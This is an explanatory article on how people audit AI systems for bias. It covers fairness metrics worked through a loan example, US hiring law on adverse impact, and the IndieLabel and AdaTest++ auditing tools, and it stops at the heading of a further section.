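# Interactive tools for auditing language models and choosing fairness metrics

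## What an audit is and what fairness metrics measure

An audit of an AI system is a systematic attempt to find out how the system behaves and whether it causes harm. The system may be a model that sorts loan applications, an image search engine or a language model like those behind chatbots. Interactive tools help people carry out audits, and other tools help people choose a fairness metric, a formula that turns one idea of fair treatment into a number.

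Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, then usually train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. Because the choice of token normally involves chance, the same request can produce different replies, so a single bad reply is weak evidence of how often bad replies occur. Users can also type anything, so auditors can check only a small fraction of the possible exchanges. Some organisations use language models to make decisions, such as ranking job applicants, and the output then affects a person who may never see it.

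*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes auditing as repeatedly testing an algorithm with inputs and observing the outputs to understand its behaviour and its possible effects on the world. For a language model, this involves five steps. First, the auditor chooses probes, which are inputs to send to the target model (the model under audit). Someone who suspects gender bias might request a reference letter for a nurse called Maria and then the same letter for a nurse called Mark. Second, the auditor reads the responses, preferably several per probe. Third, the auditor judges whether any difference, such as praising Maria's warmth but Mark's skill, is harmful, to whom, and how badly. Fourth, the auditor reports the probe, the response and the reason for concern in enough detail for a developer to reproduce the problem. Fifth, the auditor checks whether a fix worked and whether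 similar probes still fail. In practice, auditors repeat these steps, since one odd response usually suggests the next probe.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts a taxonomy of five kinds of audit used on older systems. In a code audit, the auditor inspects the source code and system design. In a noninvasive user audit, the auditor gathers users' experiences, for example by survey. A scraping audit involves sending a system repeated queries under varying conditions. A sock puppet audit involves using fake accounts to see whether different kinds of user get different treatment. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers pay many testers to do small, separate tasks. Someone auditing a language model from outside mostly works as in a scraping audit, sending queries and examining the replies. Reading the code would not help much, because the model's behaviour depends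 on billions of learned numbers.

### Why anyone asks ordinary users

Developers audit their own systems, usually before release, and outside specialists such as academics, journalists and activists audit them too. Deng and colleagues note that experts still conduct most audits. The argument for involving ordinary users is that experts miss some problems.

Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system had many other problems they had not thought to look for, such as labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Other harms appear only in real use, or only once use changes. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, began producing racist and misogynistic messages in less than 24 hours because people talked to it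 in ways its developers had not foreseen. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) makes the same two points about expert-led audits: the auditors may lack the cultural knowledge or lived experience to recognise a harm, and they may fail to anticipate the setting in which it arises.

Shen and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for users detecting, understanding or interrogating a system's problematic behaviour through their day-to-day use of it. Their best-known case began when a researcher, Madland, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only Madland. Other users posted test images, built on one another's findings and offered evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter stated that it had tested the service for bias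 beforehand. From this and three other cases, Shen and colleagues identified four phases, though many everyday audits don't reach the last: someone initiates the audit, users raise awareness of the problem, they form and test hypotheses, and ideally, someone fixes it.

Shen and colleagues list 15 cases, which they collected from high-profile incidents they already knew and from searches of news and social media. This method finds audits that attracted attention, so the cases can't be used to estimate how many harms users overlook or how often they suspect a bias that isn't there. Several of the "everyday users" were specialists. Latanya Sweeney, who found an advertisement linking her name with an arrest record, was a professor of government and technology. Shen and colleagues count her because she came across the problem during a casual search, so their definition depends on the situation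 rather than the person's skill.

The Booking.com case may be the more useful example. Users noticed that the site's hotel ratings did not match their expectations, and a researcher who had come across the same mismatch by chance then ran a formal audit to gather firmer evidence. This suggests that users are good at noticing problems, but that confirming them still requires a systematic method.

Evidence has since accumulated for generative systems too. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and identified stereotypes of disabled people as sad, lonely, inactive and mostly in wheelchairs. Companies have also begun to organise the kind of auditing that users once did unprompted. Twitter ran a "bias bounty" on its cropping algorithm in 2021, OpenAI held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic outputs, and several firms have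 taken part in "red-teaming" events, where participants try to make a model fail. Many participants are non-expert auditors, people who audit an AI system without training in AI development.

### Comparing two groups

Twitter's users could see a bad crop, but a rejected loan applicant cannot tell from the rejection how the lender treats everyone else. Detecting a biased lender requires counting decisions across many applicants, and fairness metrics are rules for that counting. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 109 metrics proposed by AI experts, with more than 20 in wide use. Most of the common ones apply to yes-or-no decisions about people from two groups. The groups are usually defined by a protected feature, a characteristic such as gender or age on which the law forbids discrimination.

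Suppose a model decides loan applications from two groups of 100 people each, and we know who is qualified, meaning who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Approvals among the qualified | 48 | 24 |
| Approvals among the unqualified | 8 | 14 |
| All approvals | 56 | 38 |

D = 1 means the model approves a person, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and G is the person's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of Group A that the model approves.

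Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Here the rates are 56% and 38%, so it fails. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. For Group B, it is 38/56, or 0.68. Neither calculation takes qualification into account.

Equal opportunity looks only at qualified people and holds when the model approves the same share of them in each group:

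P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The model approves 48 of 60 qualified applicants in Group A and 24 of 30 in Group B. Both approval rates are 80%, so the model satisfies equal opportunity.

The matching condition for unqualified people goes by the name of predictive equality:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The model wrongly approves 8 of the 40 applicants it should reject in Group A and 14 of the 70 in Group B. Both rates are 20%, so predictive equality holds. Equalized odds requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality, so it holds too.

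The outcome test starts from the approvals and works backwards. It holds when the same share of approved people is truly qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Among approved borrowers, 48 of 56 in Group A repaid (86%), compared with 24 of 38 in Group B (63%), so the outcome test fails. By demographic parity, Group B appears to be treated unfairly. But a lower repayment rate among approved borrowers is what one would expect if the lender had applied an easier standard to Group B, so someone relying on the outcome test could conclude from the same 200 decisions that Group A was treated unfairly.

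Conditional statistical parity is demographic parity among people who share a relevant feature L, such as credit history:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l

Suppose 80 applicants in Group A and 40 in Group B have a clean credit history, and the model approves 65% of people with a clean history and 20% of the rest, whatever their group. That makes 52 + 4 = 56 approvals in Group A and 26 + 12 = 38 in Group B, the same totals as before. Demographic parity still fails, but conditional statistical parity holds. Whether the gap in approvals is fair depends on whether credit history is a legitimate reason to treat people differently. If past discrimination damaged the credit histories of Group B, conditional statistical parity hides the effect of that discrimination, which an auditor may be looking for.

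The example also assumes that the auditor knows whether every applicant would repay, which real auditors rarely do. A lender learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Calculating equal opportunity or equalized odds requires that information, or an estimate of it, while demographic parity requires only the decisions and each person's group.

### Subgroups and individuals

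These are all group fairness metrics, and a model can satisfy them while treating some people very badly. For example, a lender could approve every woman under 40, every man over 40 and nobody else. If the four combinations of age and gender are equally common, women, men, younger applicants and older applicants each have an approval rate of 50%. Demographic parity then holds for gender and for age, although the lender rejects all older women and younger men.

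Subgroup fairness deals with this by applying the same group metrics to combinations of protected features. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) point out in *EARN Fairness* that these combinations multiply, leaving little data for each. Two genders, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 subgroups, so 200 applicants would leave about three people in each, too few for an approval rate to mean much.

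Individual fairness compares persons, and two metrics are common. Counterfactual fairness, as the tools for choosing metrics use the term, holds when changing only a person's protected feature leaves the decision unchanged. For a person whose other features are x, the condition is:

D(x, G = A) = D(x, G = B)

An auditor can test this by editing an application and resubmitting it, and the paired letters for Maria and Mark work the same way. The original definition, from Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, is more demanding. It uses a model of cause and effect, so changing a person's group also changes whatever the group has influenced, such as the neighbourhood where the person lives. The simpler test misses discrimination that works through such stand-ins.

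Consistency means that similar people receive the same decision. A common formula compares each person's decision with the average decision among the k people most like them:

Consistency = 1 − average over all persons i of |Dᵢ − mean D of the k nearest neighbours of i|

If the model approves an applicant (D = 1) and approves four of the five most similar people, the gap for that applicant is 0.2. A score of 1 means that no applicant has a gap. Someone has to decide which features make people similar and how heavily to weight each one, and Luo and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to using individual fairness in practice.

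The metrics above all concern outcomes. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, such as which features the model may use, and it has few standard metrics. For example, a lender might satisfy every metric above and still offend people by taking their nationality into account.

### Why the metrics conflict

It is tempting to ask the lender simply to satisfy all the metrics. Usually no lender can. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the approval rate among its qualified members and f the approval rate among its unqualified members. Then:

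Approval rate = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Share of approved people who are qualified = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Equalized odds fixes t and f at the same values in both groups, here 0.8 and 0.2, so only p, the share of qualified people, can vary. With p = 0.6, the formulas give an approval rate of 56%, and 86% of those approved are qualified. With p = 0.3, the figures are 38% and 63%. Demographic parity and the outcome test therefore fail because the groups contain different shares of qualified people. While equalized odds holds, passing the outcome test requires the model to approve no unqualified applicants (f = 0). Demographic parity requires it to approve qualified and unqualified people at the same rate (t = f), which would make the model useless.

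Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved the general result in 2016, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered models that give each person a probability-like score, and set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% turn out positive whichever group they belong to. The average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who turn out negative. Calibration corresponds roughly to the outcome test, and the two conditions on averages correspond to equalized odds. A model can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same share of positives or it predicts perfectly. Even coming close on all three requires nearly equal shares or nearly perfect prediction.

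So a lender can't fix one failure without making something else worse. To pass the outcome test, it could cut approvals of unqualified people in Group B from 14 to 4. Then 24 of the group's 28 approved borrowers (86%) would be qualified, the same share as in Group A. But Group B's approval rate would drop to 28%, the impact ratio would fall from 0.68 to 0.50, and an unqualified person would have a 20% chance of approval in Group A and about a 6% chance in Group B. To reach demographic parity by raising approvals in Group B, the lender would have to approve 56 people in that group. Only 30 are qualified, so at least 26 approvals would go to people who will not repay, and a default may hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

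Choosing the fairest of these metrics is a value judgement, and people affected by the decisions disagree about it as much as experts do. Someone who believes that the gap between 60 and 30 qualified applicants results from injustice, or from a poor measure of qualification, has a reason to want demographic parity. Someone who trusts the measure will probably care more that qualified people have equal chances. A lender may want an approval to carry the same risk in every group. The choice often gets too little thought. Luo and colleagues report that experts tend to choose metrics that are popular and easy to implement, that they sometimes reuse whatever an earlier evaluation used, and that nearly half of studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single metric.

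### The four-fifths rule and New York City's hiring law

A metric yields a number, and someone must choose the fairness threshold, the value beyond which the result counts as unfair. A fairness criterion combines a metric, the feature it is applied to and a threshold, as in "approval rates for women and men may differ by at most 10 percentage points". Luo and colleagues mention two common thresholds for comparing groups, a ratio of at least 80% and a difference of at most 10 percentage points. The same pair of rates can pass one and fail the other. Approval rates of 5% and 3% differ by only 2 points, but they fail the ratio threshold because their ratio is 60%. Rates of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 83%, which passes, but they differ by 15 points, which is over the limit.

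The 80% figure comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest rate among racial, ethnic or gender groups generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the 200 loan applicants had been applying for jobs, the impact ratio of 0.68 would have fallen below this threshold, and Group B would have needed 45 approvals instead of 38 to meet it. Enforcers may act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and may disregard larger ones that rest on very few people. An employer can also defend a test with unequal results by showing that the test is related to the job. The 0.8 threshold is therefore not a legal definition of fairness, though writers on AI often treat it as one.

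The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. It is part of the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employment practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without any intent to discriminate. In June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which declared the guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion's main objection is that employers will choose people by race to avoid liability for unequal results. The Supreme Court had reasoned differently in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), holding that the absence of bad intent does not excuse hiring procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" against a group. The dispute is similar to the one over demographic parity.

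The opinion acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion neither amends the underlying statute nor ends disparate-impact claims by private parties or under state law. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, was close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines and that the White House was reviewing the proposal. The Supreme Court is also due to hear a disparate-impact case that, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, may affect employment law.

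New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which makes this one of the few legal requirements to measure subgroups. For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, though the figure might lead to a lawsuit under other laws. The required calculation also doesn't account for which candidates were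 qualified.

*Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a September report by the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. The department has gained funding and staff under a new commissioner, and *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive action from it. That forecast is about the department as a whole, and the increased enforcement may or may not extend to hiring tools.

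### Finding failures and deciding what counts as one

A language model that scores job applications fits this framework well enough, because it makes decisions that an auditor can count by group. The two reference letters fit less easily, because there is no approval rate to compare until somebody decides what to count in the text. An auditor of such a model therefore has two tasks. The first is to find failures, which means thinking of probes, making sense of many responses and getting the findings to practitioners, the people whose job is to build, evaluate or fix AI systems. The second is to decide what counts as a failure, which may mean choosing a metric, a feature and a threshold, and having reasons for the choice. Each task has its own group of tools. Most tools for choosing metrics come from work on loans and job matches, where a table like the one above is easy to fill in.

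## IndieLabel and AdaTest++: extending a few human judgements to a whole system

To show that a content filter makes a systematic mistake, an auditor may have to label thousands of its outputs, and few volunteers would do that. Two research tools reduce the work. IndieLabel (2022) takes a few dozen labels from a non-expert auditor and predicts how that person would label thousands of other comments. AdaTest++ (2023) uses a language model to write test inputs, and the auditor judges the results and decides where to look next. Newer models have replaced the ones these teams audited, so the individual failures they found are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still build on both methods.

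### Predicting one person's opinions

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people without technical training investigate a whole system instead of complaining about single outputs. The researchers built IndieLabel to make such audits practical. Their target model was Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic text is. Publishers such as The New York Times and El País have used it to reject comments automatically or select them for human review, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

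An ordinary accuracy test would not help much here because people disagree widely about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a 2021 survey of 17,280 people, found that when Perspective rated a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half the participants agreed. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. IndieLabel therefore uses the auditor's own opinion as the standard and looks for where Perspective's ratings differ from it.

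The auditor starts by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". *IndieLabel*, the guide to the project's code (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), sets a higher minimum of 40. The sample covers the full range of scores and includes extra comments near the line between toxic and non-toxic, where a small difference of opinion changes the decision. About half a minute after the auditor finishes, the program has predicted how they would rate every comment in a much larger collection.

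The predictions come from collaborative filtering, a technique best known for recommending films. It estimates how one person would rate something from the ratings of people who have tended to agree with them. This requires data that record how each annotator (a person paid to label training examples) rated each comment, instead of one average per comment.

Suppose Ana and Ben are annotators, and Dana is the auditor. Ratings run from 0 to 4.

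| Comment | Ana | Ben | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain insult | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A reclaimed slur used between friends | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A polite sentence implying that immigrants spread disease | 3 | 1 | ? |

The public version of the tool, whose code is Lam's *indie-label*, fills in the question mark by matrix factorisation. The program gives every person and every comment a few numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. With one pair of numbers for taste, the formula is:

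Predicted rating = m + b(person) + b(comment) + p(person) × q(comment)

Here m is the average rating in the data set, say 2. The b for a person is how much harsher that person is than average, and the b for a comment is how much worse it is than average. The product p × q represents how the person's taste affects their rating of that comment.

Ana and Ben both give the insult a 3, so its b is 1 and its q is 0. The other two comments each average 2, so their b is 0, but Ana rates the slur lower than Ben does and the sentence about immigrants higher. The program can reproduce this disagreement by setting q to −1 for the slur and +1 for the sentence about immigrants, and p to +1 for Ana and −1 for Ben. Ana's rating of the slur is then 2 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 1, which is correct, and the other three ratings also fit.

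Dana rated the insult 3, so her b is 0, and she rated the slur 1, so her p is +1, like Ana's. Her predicted rating for the sentence about immigrants is therefore 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 3. If Perspective's score for that sentence corresponds to a 1, the tool shows it to Dana as something the classifier may have missed. The real program works the same way, but it uses many taste numbers instead of one and finds them by repeated small adjustments.

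This arithmetic doesn't use the words of the comment, so the program can't predict Dana's view of a comment that no annotator has rated. This means she can't type in her own sentence and see how it compares.

Once the predictions are ready, Dana chooses a listed topic or creates one. Each listed topic is a cluster of comments named after its typical words, such as "idiot_dumb_stupid_dumber". A histogram shows where Perspective's output matches her predicted ratings and where it differs. She reads the comments behind the bars, selects examples, adds notes on why each is or isn't toxic, and produces a report for the developer. An audit covering several topics takes about half an hour.

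### What 17 auditors found

Lam's team recruited 17 non-technical participants, who worked independently. The study included fixed audits and a free-form audit.

In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues chose Perspective partly because experts had already found several problems with it, such as higher toxicity scores for text containing racial or gender identity terms and for phrases associated with African American English. The 17 participants found the same sorts of problems, and also raised issues that earlier audits had underreported. Perspective gave low scores to veiled hate that perpetuates stigma and high scores to slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Some participants also found that it over-flagged comments about race or sexual assault, which matters because people discussing their own experience of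 either may need the same words as an abuser.

The study is good evidence that people without technical training can get from a hunch to a documented pattern in half an hour, but with only 17 participants it is weak evidence of how often they would. "Over-flagging" in these audits means that Perspective gave a comment a higher score than the participant thought right. Participants sometimes disagreed about the same comments. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer aimed it at someone as an insult, while others thought the word had no place in their community at all. A developer can't satisfy both groups with one setting. The participants worked alone and couldn't debate their disagreements, whereas WeAudit, a later tool, lets auditors discuss their findings.

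### When the evidence is a prediction

IndieLabel's main weakness is that Dana has never given an opinion on most of the comments counted in her audit. Stanford HAI's article reports that the team showed 20 labels were enough to train the prediction model, but it doesn't give the size of the model's error, which is important for judging the audit.

Suppose a topic contains 1,000 comments, Dana would disagree with Perspective about 100 of them, and the tool correctly predicts whether she would call a comment toxic 85% of the time. The tool would show her 85 of the real disagreements and miss the other 15. It would also show her 135 false ones, because its prediction would be wrong for 15% of the 900 comments on which she agrees with Perspective. Only 39% of the 220 apparent disagreements would be real.

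Research on similar data gives mixed results on how well anyone can predict an individual's toxicity ratings. The 2021 survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, reports that personal tuning improved the accuracy of classifiers like Perspective by 86% on average. But the baseline was a classifier with one setting for everybody, which was easy to improve on because half of the participants reject its most confident judgements. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) used a harder comparison, between personal predictions and predictions from the comment's text alone. Adding a person's rating history, survey answers and estimated demographics reduced the average error by only about 9% to 12%. Those figures are only indirect evidence about IndieLabel, because they come from language models and text embeddings (numerical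 summaries of a text's meaning) rather than from IndieLabel's filter. Still, they suggest that much of the variation between people's ratings is hard to predict.

Lam's code makes it hard for an auditor to see how uncertain the predictions are. The program sets aside a quarter of the auditor's labels for checking, which leaves 15 out of 20 for training. It pools the held-out labels with other annotators' ratings, so the resulting accuracy score would reveal little about accuracy for this auditor. The training step then discards the score. The program saves an average error, but this is the gap between Perspective's ratings and the auditor's predicted ratings, which a comment in the code calls the user's "(predicted) ground truth". A large gap could mean that Perspective and the auditor disagree, or that the predictions are poor.

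The auditor reads the comments before adding them to a report, which gives some protection. The report format stores the auditor's own decision on each example next to the predicted rating, so a developer can trust the examples more than the overall pattern. An auditor who reads critically will throw out most of the false disagreements. But people may be inclined to agree with a prediction of their own opinion that they have just seen, and reading the highlighted comments doesn't reveal the hidden ones. A claim about a whole topic, such as "Perspective is too harsh on comments about race", still depends on the predictions. The auditor could check it by rating a random sample from the topic without seeing any predictions, then comparing the ratings with the predictions. The code allows a partial version of this check, because an auditor can label more comments on a topic and retrain the model.

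A deeper problem is that collaborative filtering assumes people who agree on some comments will agree on others. Dana's predicted rating of the sentence about immigrants was based entirely on her similarity to Ana on one other comment. If Dana is relaxed about reclaimed slurs because her friends use them, and is also indifferent to insinuations about immigrants, the prediction is wrong. With few labels, a person's numbers also tend to stay close to their starting values, which pulls the predictions towards those of an average annotator. The method therefore works best for people with common opinions, but the main reason to involve end users is to hear from people whose views the annotators may not share.

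The team also built a version that predicts a group's ratings. The auditor selects characteristics such as gender, race, politics or LGBTQ status, and the program uses the median ratings of matching annotators in place of the auditor's own. This saves the auditor from labelling examples, but the 2021 survey found that no single demographic variable or experience determined how people interpreted toxic content, so twenty of Dana's own labels would probably predict her judgements better than her demographic group's ratings would.

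### Letting a language model write the tests

IndieLabel can search only the comments that annotators have rated. AdaTest, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg published in 2022, generates new examples. It borrows the cycle of testing and debugging from software engineering. The auditor writes a few probes ("tests" in AdaTest's terms), and a separate language model proposes similar ones. The auditor discards the tests that make no sense, checks how the target model handles the rest, and files them in folders by topic. The language model then uses the results to propose more tests.

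In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found that this left the auditor with too little control. An auditor couldn't tell what the language model counted as "similar", couldn't ask it for something different, and had to think up the first tests and topics unaided. Their extended version, AdaTest++, accepts requests in plain language, such as "Write sentences about friendship", and adds a "Not sure" verdict to "Pass" and "Fail". It also shows a tree of topics with the number of passes and failures in each, so the auditor can see which areas need more work.

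Writing good requests for a language model takes skill, and so does knowing where to look for bias. The team asked six researchers, who had each studied algorithms' effects on society for more than seven years, to think aloud while auditing a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative. The experts began with what they already knew about such models. One recalled research showing that the models do badly on sentences with negation, and another asked for controversial topics from Reddit. When they found a failure, they guessed its cause and tested the guess. For example, when the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert suspected that it would mislabel any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

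Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five prompt templates, editable requests that the auditor picks from a menu.

| What the auditor requests | Example from the expert sessions |
|---|---|
| A test in a certain style that mentions a certain feature | Stereotypes about religion |
| The same, with a phrase or sample sentence to follow | No openly positive words, as in "She navigates competing interests" |
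| A test that fills the gap in a sentence | An employee makes their best effort but has some slight fault |
| Tests similar to ones the auditor selects | Variations on a few saved failures |
| A list of the kinds of test that exist in an area | A list of ethnicities |

A template gives a less experienced auditor the form of an expert's question, but the auditor must still supply the content. Someone who doesn't suspect a problem with religion, for example, will not type "religion" into the gap. Of the five templates, only the request for a list helps with that.

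In one round of the loop, a participant testing Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier had come to suspect that it would treat any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative. In the folder for domestic status, they used the first template to request sentences that explain a situation and refer to a person's criminal history. The language model wrote the sentences, and the participant compared the classifier's label for each with their own judgement. They found eight failures and saved them, which raised the failure count for that branch of the tree. They then moved to the folder for religion and adapted the request to check for the same weakness there. They could also have asked for variations on the failures, or edited a sentence to see whether the label changed. Another participant edited an arithmetic question in this way, repeatedly adding "+ 5" until the answer was wrong.

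### What six practitioners found

To evaluate AdaTest++, Rastogi and colleagues recruited six practitioners from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. Five had worked with machine learning professionally, three of them for more than five years, and all six had used generative models. It is therefore unclear whether the templates work for people with no such background.

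After about 20 minutes of introduction, each participant worked unsupervised for 30 minutes. Three audited the Azure classifier for bias related to identity. This classifier can also label text as neutral. They started with some known failures and folders for 13 aspects of identity, such as age and ability. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. They started with two examples and no topics.

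| Average per participant | Azure sentiment classifier | GPT-3 bot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests marked "Fail" | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Tests marked "Pass" | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Share of failures from tests the language model wrote | 80% | 64% |

Each participant saved about 50 tests in half an hour, and nearly half were failures. The templates directly produced 37% of the failures in each task. Participants found about 0.8 failures a minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 for earlier users of plain AdaTest. Those users had an easier job because they were given a topic and starting tests, so we can't tell from this comparison whether AdaTest++ is faster. No participants did the same tasks without the new features, and Rastogi and colleagues call for further quantitative research to measure what each feature contributes.

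The participants created 27 topic folders covering 26 distinct topics of failure, since two folders overlapped. The topics included "Catholic", "Model cannot do Math" and "Making things up about fictional entities". The Azure classifier labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence about a poor family as negative. The bot invented car brands and restaurants in Seattle, and told a participant that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round.

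Rastogi and colleagues describe some of the failures, such as those about Catholicism, abortion and gun control, as under-reported in earlier research on bias in language models. For example, the Azure classifier gave a negative label both to a sentence about Democrats supporting gun control and abortion and to one about Republicans opposing abortion and wanting tax cuts. They say these failures need more auditing to establish their causes. A few of their other classifications are a stretch. They count the bot's answer that Radiohead is probably the best band as an allocational harm (an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities). Several such answers might reveal a preference for Western culture, but they don't deprive anyone of a resource.

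One participant answered "Not sure" when judging whether "negative" was the wrong label for "She is an illegal immigrant". The answer depends on whether sentiment means the writer's attitude or the unpleasantness of the situation, and the task description didn't specify. The same ambiguity also affects tests that participants marked as failures, such as a negative label for "She was born with a mental illness". A developer who meant the classifier to detect unpleasant situations could reject many of the reported failures.

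Participants also had trouble with the auditing itself. Rastogi and colleagues single out confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but didn't try unbiased sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether mentioning the group alone changed the label. Two participants who believed that the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the questions it answered correctly. The pass and fail counts in the tree therefore depend on what participants chose to test and save, so they don't measure the system's failure rate.

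Other participants had a hunch but couldn't turn it into a request. The one investigating religion was sure there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but couldn't write a neutral sentence that touched on prejudice. Some struggled to sort saved tests into sensible groups, or didn't know when they had enough evidence to stop. But most participants seemed to get used to the templates. They wrote more tests themselves in the first half of the session and used the templates more in the second. In the GPT-3 task, people with more AI experience found more failures, but there were only three people per task, so that could easily be chance.

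### What each method depends on

IndieLabel needs a large collection of texts that many people have rated, with a record of who gave which rating. Such collections exist for toxicity, because companies and researchers have paid for them, but rarely for other questions an auditor might ask about a chatbot's output, such as whether a reference letter is condescending. A chatbot also writes new text each time, so its replies have no existing ratings. An auditor could collect a fixed set of replies and pay annotators to rate them, but this would require much of the labour that IndieLabel was meant to save.

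AdaTest++ needs no ratings and works on any model that takes text as input. It does need a language model that can write useful tests, and that model has gaps of its own. Rastogi and colleagues expected plain AdaTest's suggestions to lack diversity, because language models' output doesn't adequately represent the diversity of the real world. In the question-answering task, GPT-3 both wrote the suggestions and was the model under audit. It still suggested questions that it then answered wrongly, so a model can help to expose some of its own failures. But if a model has learned little of a community's slang, it is unlikely to suggest tests that use it, and the auditor will see no sign that anything is missing. Requests in plain language can fill the gap only when the auditor knows what to ask for. Participants in the study often drew on their own lives. One wrote maths questions because a child's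 textbook was lying nearby.

The tools also save different kinds of work, since AdaTest++ generates tests and IndieLabel predicts the user's judgements. Participants using AdaTest++ judged every saved test themselves, so each verdict reliably records that person's opinion, but this limits the audit to about 100 tests an hour. IndieLabel covers thousands of comments in the same time, but most of its verdicts are predictions that may be wrong. An auditor could use generated tests to find a suspicious area and then predicted labels to estimate how far the problem extends, if someone had collected suitable ratings.

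### What became of the tools

Rastogi and colleagues released AdaTest++ as a branch of Microsoft's public AdaTest code. Its central idea is that a model proposes tests and a person judges them. AI agents have since extended this idea by suggesting probes and also drafting the audit report.

IndieLabel moved further beyond the laboratory. Its creators and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a group that collects reports of flaws in AI systems, put a public version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and applications. Users can send their reports from it to the alliance's AI Vulnerability Database. Recent research also treats the end-user audit as a model to follow. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system with which communities evaluate language models, also aims to put a community's own questions at the centre, but it collects people's real conversations and asks what they wanted and whether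 they got it, so it doesn't need a stock of rated comments. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project to design auditing tools with teachers in Hawaiʻi, cites IndieLabel as an example of better support for ordinary auditors. It also observes that researchers have paid less attention to tools for specific communities and the harms they experience.

Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically, including in evaluations of language models. Anyone who used it to certify that a chatbot's replies were harmless relied on a classifier that, according to IndieLabel's auditors, missed veiled hate. The public version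 of IndieLabel reads Perspective's scores from a saved file, so it could keep running after the shutdown, but its users would be auditing a system that no developer can fix.

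## Browser tools for comparing many model outputs without programming

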